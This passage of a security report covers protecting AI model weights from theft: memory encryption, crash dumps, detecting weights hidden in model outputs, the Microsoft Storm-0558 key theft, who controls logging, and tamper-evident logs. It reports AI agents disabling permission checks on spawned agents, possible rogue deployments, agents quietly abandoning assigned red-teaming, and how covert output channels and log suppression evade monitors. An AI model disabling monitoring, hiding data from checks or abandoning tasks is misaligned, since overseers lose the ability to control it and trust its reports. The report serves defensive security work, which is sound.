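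Published accounts disagree about whether newer accelerators encrypt their memory. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, explain that the H100 must hold code and data in readable form in its memory while it computes. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes the same weakness in the H100 but reports that the next generation, the B100, encrypts its memory. Jain and colleagues write that both generations control access to memory without encrypting it, while Asad and Grunseid describe weights as encrypted in the newer generation's memory. The disagreement matters mostly for attacks that open the chip's packaging to probe its memory, which Gu and colleagues list as outside NVIDIA's threat model. A developer concerned about state attackers cannot exclude such attacks so easily. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements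 About AI Development*, warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

For most developers, people and programs inside the protected machine are the larger problem. Gu and colleagues note that the confidential virtual machine holds the sensitive code and data before the accelerator receives them, so anyone who compromises it also defeats the accelerator's protection. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in both Intel's and AMD's versions of the technology. An attacker may not need a flaw, because attestation measures the software loaded at launch. If the developer's approved software includes a remote login or a debugger, the machine passes the check and an engineer inside it can read the weights. Of the routes in Fernhill's table, confidential computing would largely close memory reads from outside the machine but would not change interactive sessions.

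Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiler turns off detailed tracing in confidential mode. This is by design, so that protected memory cannot leak through the profiler. They had to enable a separate debug mode for some timing measurements, so a reviewer should ask about both confidential mode and debug mode.

Jain and colleagues offer a software alternative that scrambles the layout of weights in accelerator memory, so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. It needs no special hardware, but it does not protect against someone who controls the host's operating system. They say the method is meant to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy. It also creates no new record of access.

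### Disabling dumps and limiting sessions

Disabling crash dumps removes one route to the weights with little downside, but on Linux it takes two settings. According to *coredump.conf(5)*, a system set not to store dumps can still write each one to disk temporarily for analysis. Setting the maximum size for analysis to zero as well leaves only a log entry of the crash, with no copy of the memory.

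Accelerator dumps have their own settings, including options to leave out memory. In both of vLLM's worked examples, dumps made with those options still identified the function that failed, so engineers can often find a fault without saving the weights. vLLM advises against enabling these dumps in production because they slow the system down, but an engineer can turn them on for a single job. A reviewer therefore needs each job's startup settings as well as the company's general policy.

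For people who must work on live machines, a developer can require a colleague's approval and end the session after a fixed time, as Anthropic does for access to weights. Any recorded session without an approval then needs an explanation. Fewer sessions also make it practical to record each one in full and have somebody read the recording. However, the approving colleague knows only the engineer's stated reason, not what the engineer will do. These rules also do not cover programs with permanent access.

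### Weights hidden in model outputs

The last route in Fernhill's table uses the model's ordinary replies. A server that answers customers has to send data out, so a developer cannot block all its outgoing traffic. An attacker who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in the wording of replies and collect them through a customer account. Rinberg and colleagues designed a check for this, intended as a step from RAND's security level 3 to level 4.

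A language model writes one token at a time. For each one, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, a second computer should pick the same token. Tiny rounding differences sometimes change the choice, but in the experiments only about 2 percent of tokens were open to such changes.

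The check has three steps. The server that handles customer requests logs every prompt, reply, seed and model version. A separate, isolated server then takes a random sample of the logged replies and recalculates which token the model should have chosen at each position. Staff investigate replies that differ too much from the recalculated tokens. Because the verification server already has the full reply, it can process all positions in one pass, which is several times more efficient than generating the reply from scratch.

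Honest servers also produce some differences, so the check scores each token by how plausibly rounding could explain it. This limits how much an attacker can send, because if the check would accept any of *k* tokens at a position, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ *k* bits. That is zero bits for one acceptable token, one bit for two, and about 16 bits for the whole vocabulary. A token with a failing score counts as suspicious if it ranks among the model's top choices and as dangerous if it ranks lower.

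Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B, they calculated that an attacker could use less than 0.5 percent of the reply traffic to carry stolen data. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Checking a small sample can be enough, because if one percent of replies carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one.

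The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the abstract gives it as less than 1 percent and the list of results gives 0.01 percent. At 0.01 percent per token, about 5 percent of honest 500-token replies would contain a false alarm, and at 1 percent nearly all of them would.

A follow-up paper showed how much detection depends on the alarm rule, which Rinberg and colleagues had left to each company. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the earlier classifier with a rule that raised an alarm at the first token labelled dangerous. In simulated streams of 250 replies, this rule raised an alarm on nearly every honest stream and missed every stream from an attacker who did not know the seed. It missed them because the attacker chose only from the model's top tokens, which the classifier labelled suspicious but never dangerous.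 Keri Warr of Anthropic is an author of both papers.

Their replacement adds up weak evidence over many replies. It starts with a score of 1 and after each reply multiplies it by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

where *A* is 1 if the reply contains a difference that rounding is unlikely to explain and 0 if it does not, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest replies contain one, and λ sets the size of the step using earlier replies only. For an honest server this factor averages no more than 1, so the score rarely grows. The system runs seven such scores, each with a different threshold for what counts as unlikely, and alarms when their average reaches 200. The chance of a false alarm stays below one percent however long the system runs, provided that the prompts and the serving system still resemble those used for calibration.

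Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found that this test caught the same attack in every stream on all four models they tried, after a median of 6 to 14 replies, with no false alarms. But when the attacker knew the seed, the test caught none of the streams leaking 0.03 bits per token from Qwen3-30B. At that rate, leaking the two terabytes in the example would take more than 500 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,400. The method therefore protects a whole model much better than a small secret, such as the key to an encrypted backup.

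Both methods depend on a complete and accurate log of outputs. Rinberg and colleagues warn that the check fails if some replies go unlogged, if the log holds an innocent reply while the server sends a different one, or if somebody alters the entries later. They also require that the attacker cannot predict which replies the verification server will check. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker cannot change the recorded replies. Fernhill's output log omits customers whose contracts forbid it to keep their conversations, so its entry in the table is "Part". To cover those customers, Fernhill would have to check a sample of their replies before deleting them.

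## The Microsoft signing key stolen in 2021 to 2023

In May 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China began using a secret Microsoft key to read other people's email. The theft of the key is the best-documented example of a closely guarded secret leaving a company without any log showing how. The fullest account is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of federal officials and private security experts who questioned Microsoft, its customers and its competitors.

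### What a signing key does

When someone logs in to an email service, the login system issues a token, a short piece of data that names the user, and signs it with a secret signing key. The mail server checks the signature with a matching public key. If the signature is valid, the server opens the mailbox without asking for a password. Anyone who has the secret key can create a validly signed token for any user.

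Microsoft ran separate login systems for personal accounts and for organisations. Storm-0558 had a key from 2016 that should have worked only for personal accounts. But according to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the company began publishing both systems' public keys in one list in 2018. Its software library checked that a signature was valid but not that it came from the right kind of key. When developers connected the mail system to the list in 2022, they wrongly assumed the library checked both. The old key could then open almost any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

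The key should also have been out of use by then, because Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft replaced such keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after the manual process contributed to a major outage. It had no alert to tell staff that an old key was still active.

### How the State Department noticed

The US State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion. On 15 June 2023 its security team saw unusual access to its mail systems, and the next day a custom alert called "Big Yellow Taxi" went off several times. The alert used a log named MailItemsAccessed, which tracks access to Exchange Online mailboxes. The department's staff had used the log to list the applications that normally opened mailboxes and to flag departures from that pattern. Microsoft sold this log only with a premium licence, which the department had bought. The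 alert had produced false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or compromised devices. On 26 June it found that the intruders were using tokens that its login system had never issued, signed with the 2016 key. The Cyber Safety Review Board counted 22 affected organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The intruders had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Their victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China.

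Once Microsoft had revoked the key, its own systems no longer signed anything with it, so any new signature had to come from the intruders. Microsoft used this to trace their activity and believes it identified every target. The start date is less certain. Microsoft gave 15 May, but the Board heard that the intrusion could have started earlier, because the company's standard practice was to keep the relevant logs for only 30 days.

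Most victims could not check Microsoft's account of the intrusion. Microsoft switched on the detailed log, MailItemsAccessed, for the Commerce Department afterwards, but it had not collected the earlier data because the department had lacked the premium licence. It first told the department that the hackers had taken data on 21 June, and later provided logs that showed access from 6 June. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had the same problem with the British victims. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reproduced the attack with its own tokens and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in MailItemsAccessed. Few victims, if any, apart from the State Department had that log.

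### Microsoft's explanation and its correction

In July 2023 Microsoft said how the hackers obtained the key was "a matter of ongoing investigation", according to TechTarget's *Microsoft still investigating stolen MSA key from email attacks*. Microsoft's investigators drew up 46 theories, from an insider stealing the key when Microsoft created it to a quantum computer breaking the encryption. For each theory, a team tried to prove how the theft happened, that it could not happen the same way again, and that Microsoft would now detect it.

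On 6 September 2023 Microsoft announced that its technical investigation had concluded and published this sequence:

1. In April 2021 the system that signed tokens for personal accounts crashed and saved a crash dump. The dump should have left out secrets, but a race condition, a fault that depends on the exact timing of events, let the key in.
2. Microsoft's scanners did not detect the key. Staff believed that the dump was free of key material and moved it from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, which had an internet connection. Microsoft called this consistent with its standard debugging process.
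3. Storm-0558 later compromised the corporate account of an engineer who had access to the debugging environment.
4. The hackers took the key from the dump. Microsoft had no logs with specific evidence of this step "due to log retention policies", but called it the most probable way they got the key.

On 12 March 2024, Microsoft added a correction at the top of the same page that changed the central part of its explanation.

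| Point | September 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The dump | A dump from April 2021 contained the key | Microsoft has not found a dump containing the key |
| The race condition | It let the key into the dump | It affected only whether a dump could leave the secure environment |
| The move | Consistent with standard debugging | Nothing prohibited it then, so it could have happened; Microsoft prohibits it now |
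| The scanners | They missed the key, and Microsoft has fixed this | Investigators have found limits in the scanning technology, which Microsoft will address |
| The investigation | Concluded | Continuing |

Microsoft kept a more general version as its "leading hypothesis", in which operational errors let key material leave the signing environment and the hackers reached it in the debugging environment through the engineer's account.

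The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft had no evidence or logs showing that the key was ever in a crash dump or taken from one, and had only theorised that this was technically feasible. Microsoft realised soon after publication that its September account was inaccurate and told the Board so in November, but it considered the errors "not material". It published the correction more than six months after the original, following repeated questions from the Board. The Board reported that Microsoft had come to consider the crash-dump theory no more probable than the others. The words "leading hypothesis" in the correction therefore express more confidence in a leak through the debugging environment than the Board's account supports.

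There is stronger evidence that the hackers compromised the engineer's account. The engineer worked for Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft acquired in 2020, and Microsoft believes that the hackers had compromised the engineer's device before the acquisition. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials. Between April and August 2021, the hackers used this access to enter the corporate network and look for documents about identity systems. Microsoft has no direct evidence linking this intrusion to the stolen key, and connects the two mainly because it knows of no other intrusion by the same group. It considers theft by an insider unlikely because it found no sign of one.

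How and when the key was stolen therefore remains unproven. The years 2021 to 2023 fit Microsoft's leading hypothesis, but the key had existed since 2016 and could have been stolen at any time before the attacks. In April 2025, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) still referred only to the attack vectors that "we suspect the actor used".

This case matters to anyone judging a finding of no access because Microsoft searched for signs of an intrusion into its identity system and found none, even though forged tokens showed that someone had taken the key. If the hackers had never used the key, Microsoft could have sincerely said, based on that search, that nobody had taken it.

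Longer retention might not have settled the question either. If Microsoft's September account had been right, a complete log of the debugging environment would have shown an engineer's account opening a file that it was allowed to open and that staff believed contained no key. That entry probably would not have raised an alarm in 2021, though it could have helped investigators in 2023, when they knew what to look for.

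### What Microsoft changed in its logging

Microsoft announced the first changes for customers in July 2023, within weeks of the discovery. In *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, it promised to add detailed logs of email access, and more than 30 other types of log data, to its standard service at no extra cost. It also raised the default retention period for standard customers from 90 to 180 days. CISA's director welcomed the decision after "working collaboratively for over a year", so CISA and Microsoft had been discussing the matter since before the intrusion. Premium customers kept a default of one year and could extend it to ten, as Microsoft explained that October.

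Practical 365's *Microsoft's Glacial Progress to Improve Purview Audit* (2023) reported that standard customers would not get MailItemsAccessed, the log that had exposed the hackers, until June 2024. Federal agencies began getting the expanded logs in February 2024, when CISA announced that every agency using Microsoft's audit service would have them regardless of its licence.

None of this could restore older records. Wes Miller (2023), an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, said that Microsoft was advising customers to examine their logs from April 2021 to June 2023. By his account, standard customers could by then look back only to June 2023, and premium customers only to September 2022. Only premium customers who had set up their logs correctly before April 2021, or who had been exporting them since that year, could have had logs for the whole period.

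The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that every cloud provider log all access to its signing systems and the keys in them, and analyse those logs continuously. It advised keeping the logs while a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. For the 2016 key, which Microsoft revoked in June 2023, that would have meant keeping logs from 2016 until at least mid-2025. The Board also wanted customers to receive logs of all access to their business data, including access by the provider, free and by default.

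Inside the company, Microsoft's *September 2024 progress report* (2024) described several changes that bear directly on the suspected route. Microsoft had:

- moved its signing keys into hardware security modules, specialised devices that hold keys and use them without releasing them, and automated their replacement
- added alerts that notify staff of any interaction with the signing-key systems
- restricted access to crash dumps from the production environment
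- set a two-year retention period for the security logs of its identity systems.

Microsoft was still extending the two-year minimum to the rest of its production systems and marked its work on the Board's logging recommendations as in progress. By April 2025 it had also moved the signing service for personal accounts to confidential virtual machines. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives of the wider security programme as having reached their target, three as close and twelve as having made significant progress.

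Free logs and longer retention did not prevent a new gap in customers' records, because the missing logs never arrived. In September 2024, a bug in Microsoft's internal monitoring software caused the partial loss of more than two weeks of security logs for several services, including the login system and the audit service, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Microsoft told the outlet that it had contacted every affected customer, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two who had lost data and had not heard from the company.

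### How far the comparison with weights holds

A signing key of a common type fits in about two kilobytes, so the two-terabyte example checkpoint is about a billion times larger. A thief could send a key in one short message or copy it out by hand. A limit of ten gigabytes a day on outgoing traffic would not stop that, but it would stretch the theft of the whole checkpoint over 200 days. A reviewer can also search the traffic record for a transfer of that size. If the developer can show that no unexplained transfer that large left its network, this is good evidence that nobody sent out the full set of weights that way, though a similar search for a key would be almost worthless.

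The size advantage is smaller for transfers inside the company. In the sequence Microsoft first described, employees moved the dump out of the production network as part of their ordinary work. A developer's engineers could do the same with a dump from a failed training job, and because accelerator dumps are large, a big transfer to a debugging environment would look normal. The weights would then be on a network with more users and perhaps weaker controls. Egress limits would still protect the weights if they covered that network, so a reviewer should ask whether they do.

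A single dump may also be less useful to someone stealing weights than to someone stealing a key. One dump can hold an entire key, but the example checkpoint fills at least eleven accelerators, so the thief would need a dump from each. A crash that stops a whole job may produce all of those dumps at once. A developer also has a better chance of finding weights in a dump than Microsoft had of finding a key, because it can search for blocks of numbers that match its own checkpoint, although rounding the weights would prevent an exact match.

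In another respect, the theft of weights is harder to detect and stop. Storm-0558 had to present its forged tokens to Microsoft's servers, where each use could be noticed. When Microsoft found out, it revoked the key and the stolen copy stopped working. Stolen weights can be used without contacting the developer, and nobody can revoke them. There may be no equivalent of the State Department's alert, so a developer whose logs missed the copying might never learn of the theft.

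## Who runs the logging system and can switch it off

When someone reads a checkpoint, the log entry passes through several programs before an investigator can search for it. The developer's staff usually run most of these programs, and any of those staff members could stop the entry from arriving, either deliberately, to hide a theft, or accidentally, by changing a setting for an unrelated reason.

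### From the machine to the search tool

Fernhill, the invented developer from the coverage table, handles the audit trails of its serving machines in four steps. A collector, a small program on each machine, picks up events from the operating system. A forwarder receives events from many machines, drops those that someone has marked as noise and passes on the rest. A central store keeps them. Analysts search the stored events with a tool that also raises alerts when entries match a rule.

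| Step | Who can usually change it | How they could hide a read |
|---|---|---|
| Collector | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine | Stop it, or remove the rule that records opened weight files |
| Forwarder | The team that runs the logging service | Drop one account's entries, or send them to a store nobody searches |
| Central store | Administrators of the store | Delete entries or shorten the retention period |
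| Search tool | Security analysts | Exclude an account from a query, or silence an alert |

Stopping a collector is the crudest way to disable logging and the easiest to notice, because the machine stops sending records. A filter is harder to spot. If an engineer sets the forwarder to drop file reads by "eval-runner", every machine keeps sending its other records and appears to work normally. The engineer may have a legitimate reason, since routine loading can produce 200,000 such entries a day. Excluding entries in the search tool does the least damage, because they stay in the store and a reviewer who writes a new query will find them.

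When someone reads from a cloud bucket, the provider creates the log entry, so Fernhill's staff have no collector to stop. They do choose which entries to keep and where to send them, but the provider logs changes to those settings by default, as control-plane operations. An engineer who switches off the log of bucket reads therefore leaves a record of doing so. On a serving machine, an engineer with administrator rights may be able to stop the collector and also remove the evidence.

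Operating systems offer some protection for logs on the machine itself. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists strict permissions on the log folder and a Linux setting that lets programs add to a file but not overwrite it. These restrict ordinary programs, but an administrator can lift them, edit the file and put them back. A better defence is for the collector to send each entry to a central store within seconds. An intruder who gains administrator rights can then suppress later entries but cannot take back the one that recorded the login. Cryptographic methods can expose later changes to the central store, but they do not protect entries that never reached it.

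### Separation of duties

Accountants have long had different people pay invoices and check bank statements, so that stealing money and hiding the theft takes two people. For model weights, this separation of duties means that people who can read a checkpoint should not be able to change the logging of those reads, and people who run the log store should not be able to read the weights on their own.

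Companies often give the same people access to model weights and control over logging without deciding to. The engineers who keep a research cluster running usually need administrator rights on its machines, and those rights let them both read the checkpoints on the shared disk and stop the log collector. An engineer who cannot edit the logging settings directly may still be able to join the group that can, or change the code that generates the settings. Any account that can both read weights and change logging can take weights and hide the theft. A reviewer therefore needs a list of the accounts that can read weights, a list of the accounts that can change logging, and the names of the people who can add accounts to either list.

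Anthropic's published plans partly address who can change logging. The page that tracks versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026) still lists non-binding plans from October 2024 to remove persistent high-privilege access to weights, define new production infrastructure in code, have the security team review infrastructure changes and bring the major security logs into one platform. If logging settings count as infrastructure, a researcher could not change them alone under these plans. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 31 August, the company has since reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, though it gave no figures. Having fewer such accounts makes theft less likely, but a reviewer would still want to know whether any of the remaining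 accounts can change logging.

Who could hide a read also depends on who holds the logs.

| Who holds the logs | Who could hide a read | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Research infrastructure team | Its members, including their own reads | Only records outside their control, such as the cloud provider's log of setting changes |
| Security team | Its members, by deleting entries; infrastructure engineers, by stopping collectors | Security staff seldom need the weights, and a stopped collector leaves a gap they can notice |
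| A separate cloud account | Administrators of the whole cloud organisation, who may control both accounts | An intruder in the research account cannot delete entries already sent |
| Cloud provider | The provider's staff, for their own access | The developer's staff cannot edit the provider's own copy, but by default it omits file reads |
| Outside custodian | The developer's staff, by not sending entries | They cannot delete entries the custodian already has |

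Moving the logs to a separate account under the security team costs little and avoids the worst arrangement, in which the people with the easiest access to the weights also keep the records. An outside custodian gives an outside reviewer more assurance, because the developer's managers cannot order it to delete records after an incident. But the custodian receives only what the developer sends, so it would not know about a cluster that nobody had connected to the logging system. The logs would also reveal the names of files, accounts and machines to the custodian and to anyone who broke into its systems. Under any arrangement, someone can still stop records at their source, so the developer needs a way to detect missing entries.

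### Gaps that nobody intended

Thieves and a company's own settings can both leave gaps in the record. A setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use disabled its biological-misuse filters and their logging for eleven months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people had access through the affected platforms, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Anthropic did not consider those platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report, which it published during the gap.

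To find what it had missed, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message people had sent in that period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people deliberately testing the model's limits. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. A developer that lost its log of checkpoint reads would usually have no such transcripts to review.

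The Next Web did not report how Anthropic discovered the setting. The gap closed in April 2026, the same month an outside tip exposed contractors' misuse of a stolen key on the same platforms. The tip may have led staff to the setting, but this is a guess. Anthropic concluded there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us" and raised its February rating of the risk from very low to low.

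In the case of the deleted jobs, logging was missing because it had never covered the employee involved, not because anyone had switched it off. According to ai.rud.is, the employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks disabled, and Anthropic was not monitoring those either. Staff noticed the problem when the jobs disappeared. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the checks from being disabled. Its August risk report, quoted by thezvi, still acknowledged that monitoring did not cover all employees or all use of such clusters. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models.

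Cybersecurity Dive reported that Microsoft lost some customer security logs in September 2024. After a faulty change, the collecting software on some machines kept gathering events but stopped uploading them to the central store. Each machine held the events in a temporary store of limited size, and when that filled up, new events overwrote the oldest. Restarting the software uploaded only the events that remained. Microsoft's engineers took several days to notice the problem, and customers learned of the loss from Microsoft's notices, if they received them. Because the loss was partial, a customer looking at the affected logs would have seen fewer entries than usual, which could also have meant two weeks of low activity.

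*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a post on the engineering blog yage.ai, observes that in the failures Anthropic disclosed, the detection systems almost never caught the problem first. In one of those failures, someone had misconfigured the filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of training data, and the filters had no effect for several model generations, until staff investigated odd behaviour in a new model.

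### Alerts when a log goes quiet

Detecting a missing record requires some way to determine that it should have arrived. The simplest method is a heartbeat, a short record that each collector sends at a fixed interval, say once a minute, even when nothing has happened. The central store raises an alert if five minutes pass without one. If each heartbeat also carries a running count of entries sent, the store can compare that count with what it received and detect losses in transit. This kind of check suits faults like Microsoft's, in which the collector worked but the upload failed.

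Heartbeats would keep arriving if somebody filtered out the reads by "eval-runner", so Fernhill also needs to monitor the number of entries of each kind on each machine. If 500 machines each leave 400 read entries a day and one machine's entries vanish, the total falls from 200,000 to 199,600, which nobody would notice on a chart, but that machine's own count falls from 400 to zero.

The log that Anthropic's setting switched off held only what the classifiers flagged, so a long run with no entries could be mistaken for good behaviour. If the log had recorded every message checked, the number of entries would have dropped to zero on the day the setting took effect. For the same reason, a developer should record every read of a weight file, not only the reads that a rule marks as suspicious.

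None of these alerts covers a machine that was never connected to the central store. If nobody connects a new cluster, no alert will report that its logs have stopped, because it never sent any. Fernhill can find it only by comparing the machines that send logs with a separate list, such as the cloud provider's bill.

Changes to the logging settings should have their own log. Each entry should record the old and new values, who made the change and who approved it, and it should go to a store that neither person can edit. The system should alert another team before the change takes effect, because a change that stops logging may also stop the alert. Exceptions should expire. If Anthropic's setting had expired every 30 days, someone would have had to renew it about ten times and could have asked each time what else it switched off.

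The yage.ai post recommends separating safety switches from logging, so that turning off a filter cannot turn off the record of what went through. A stricter rule for weights would block loading a checkpoint onto any machine whose logging has stopped. This would prevent unlogged loading, but it would also turn every logging fault into an outage for researchers or customers, who will then press for exemptions.

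A reviewer can learn a lot by asking for a list of past logging outages, with the start, end and cause of each and how staff discovered it. A developer with hundreds of machines will almost certainly have had some outages, so an empty list probably means that nobody was checking for them.

### AI agents with administrator rights

AI agents now do much of the work on these systems, including starting jobs, editing settings and repairing clusters. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that its staff were running so many autonomous agents that older methods of controlling access and monitoring activity were no longer suitable. An agent often works with the permissions of the employee who launched it. If that employee is allowed to restart a log collector, the agent is too, and the log shows the same account for both unless the developer gives agents their own identities.

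METR concluded from its pilot assessment that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could make them highly robust. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, published by METR, Rein (2026) writes that AI systems still seem fairly bad at hiding what they do, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs. But logs help against a hostile agent only if the agent cannot subvert them. Rein advises developers to treat the systems that record and display agents' activity as security-critical, and everything an agent produces as untrusted.

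An AI agent can choose some of the text in its log entries, such as file names and commands. Anthropic plans to have AI systems search its central logs, so an agent could try to write entries that mislead those systems.

Current practice falls short of Rein's advice. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* reports that most agents keep their logs in a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the cybersecurity centre of the US standards agency NIST has called for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives companies that develop agents the job of building the logging, and companies that deploy them the job of protecting it and setting up the alerts. An AI company that runs its own agents has both jobs, so it has to divide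 them between its own teams.

A developer can have a separate gateway record what an agent does with model weights, on a machine where the agent has no permissions, and send the records to an account the agent cannot reach. It can also require a human to approve any change to logging. Having one agent read the weights and another run the logs is a weaker safeguard than dividing those jobs between two people, because agents built on the same model may make the same choices and can influence one another. In one Anthropic experiment, an agent decided to stop looking for new ways to make a model misbehave and wrote this in a notebook it shared with other agents. Several others stopped too, and staff found out three days later, when slow progress led someone to read the notebook. Anthropic uses automated review for infrastructure changes, so one copy of Claude could write a change to the logging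 settings and another could approve it unless a human has to sign off.

Anthropic's monitoring looks for agents that try to make themselves or other agents harder to observe. However, Anthropic acknowledges in its August report, as quoted by thezvi, that the system "offers some simple ways to disable monitoring". It left the details out of the public version and found that its models did not name these weaknesses when asked to guess. Anthropic already knew of vulnerabilities more severe than any that METR's staff member found in the system.

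Outside reviewers have little information about who controls logging because, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), developers do not disclose what share of their internal agent activity they monitor. The paper proposes that evaluators check the monitoring of agent activity involving model weights and test whether agents can make their own traffic bypass it. Evaluators could test weight logs in a similar way by telling an agent with ordinary staff permissions to switch off the log of checkpoint reads on a test cluster, then seeing whether it succeeds and how long the security team takes to notice.

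## How tamper-evident logs work and what they cannot show

An engineer who controls Fernhill's central store could delete the entry for a checkpoint read, or change the name in it, months later. A tamper-evident log lets others detect such tampering but cannot prevent it. Nearly all designs rely on cryptographic hashes.

A cryptographic hash function turns any data, from one word to a two-terabyte checkpoint, into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash. If an auditor writes down a file's hash today and computes the same hash from it next year, the file has not changed.

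### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, the logging program calculates each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. The four-character hashes below are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:14 eval-runner read part 17 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 02:15 dana read part 18 | 7c1e | b94d |
| 3 | 02:16 eval-runner read part 19 | b94d | 20fa |

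Suppose Dana later edits entry 2 to name "eval-runner". The hash of entry 2 changes to, say, 5d03, but entry 3 still contains b94d, so anyone who recalculates the chain finds a mismatch. Dana can write 5d03 into entry 3, but that changes the hash of entry 3 from 20fa. In a longer log, the hash of every later entry would change too. A reviewer who kept the old final hash can therefore detect a change anywhere in the log.

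Hash chaining takes very little computing time. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) measured tens of microseconds per entry for a log of AI workflows. In 2,000 randomised trials, the check detected every change that Nakrani made to a finished log. This result follows from the mathematics of hash chaining, so the trials mostly tested the software.

To check one entry in a hash chain, a reviewer needs data on every entry between that one and the final hash. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that proving one randomly chosen entry belongs to a chain of 80 million could take 800 megabytes of data. Their prototype used a tree instead and needed about three kilobytes for the same proof.

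### A tree of eight entries

A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs. For eight entries, the logging program hashes each entry to get h1 to h8. It then hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, does the same with the other pairs, and keeps pairing the results until a single hash, the root, covers all eight entries.

```
                  root
             /            \
        h1234              h5678
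        /   \              /   \
     h12     h34        h56     h78
     / \     / \        / \     / \
   h1  h2  h3  h4     h5  h6  h7  h8
```

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, Fernhill gives the reviewer the entry and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The reviewer hashes entry 3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. If the result matches the root the reviewer already holds, entry 3 is in the log exactly as Fernhill presented it. This is called an inclusion proof, and it does not require the reviewer to see the other seven entries.

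Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. Crosby and Wallach's proofs were larger partly because each also contained a path to the newest entry. If 500 machines each load the example checkpoint once a day in eight-megabyte pieces, they add 125 million entries a day, or about 1,450 a second, and the log reaches a billion entries in eight days. The 2009 prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing.

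A consistency proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose the reviewer saved the root when the log had six entries. That root was the hash of h1234 and h56. Fernhill now supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The reviewer combines h1234 with h56 and checks the result against the saved root, then combines h56 with h78 to get h5678, combines h1234 with that, and checks the result against the new root. If both match, the first six entries are the same in both logs, because both calculations use the same h1234 and h56.

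Inclusion proofs reveal a little about other entries. An outsider who receives h4 could guess likely texts for entry 4, such as a read of part 20 by "eval-runner" at a certain second, and hash each guess until one matches. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

### Proving that a search missed nothing

Crosby and Wallach also designed a proof that search results are complete, which matters for a finding that nobody accessed the weights. Each hash in the tree carries a label summarising the entries below it, such as a yes-or-no flag for reads by accounts outside an approved list. If either of two neighbouring entries is flagged, the hash above them is flagged too, and so on up to the root. When a reviewer asks for all flagged reads, the log server returns them with the labelled hashes of the branches it left out, so the reviewer can see that none of those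 branches is flagged. If no entry is flagged, the server returns only the unflagged root, even for a log of a billion entries.

The developer has to choose the labels when it creates the log, so a reviewer cannot get this kind of proof for a question that nobody anticipated. A dishonest log operator could also drop the flag just above a suspicious entry. Anyone who asked for an inclusion proof of that entry would see the error, but random checks would probably miss one bad entry in a billion. The machine that sent the entry should therefore request an inclusion proof immediately.

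The same labels allow a company to delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else.

### Attacks on the log

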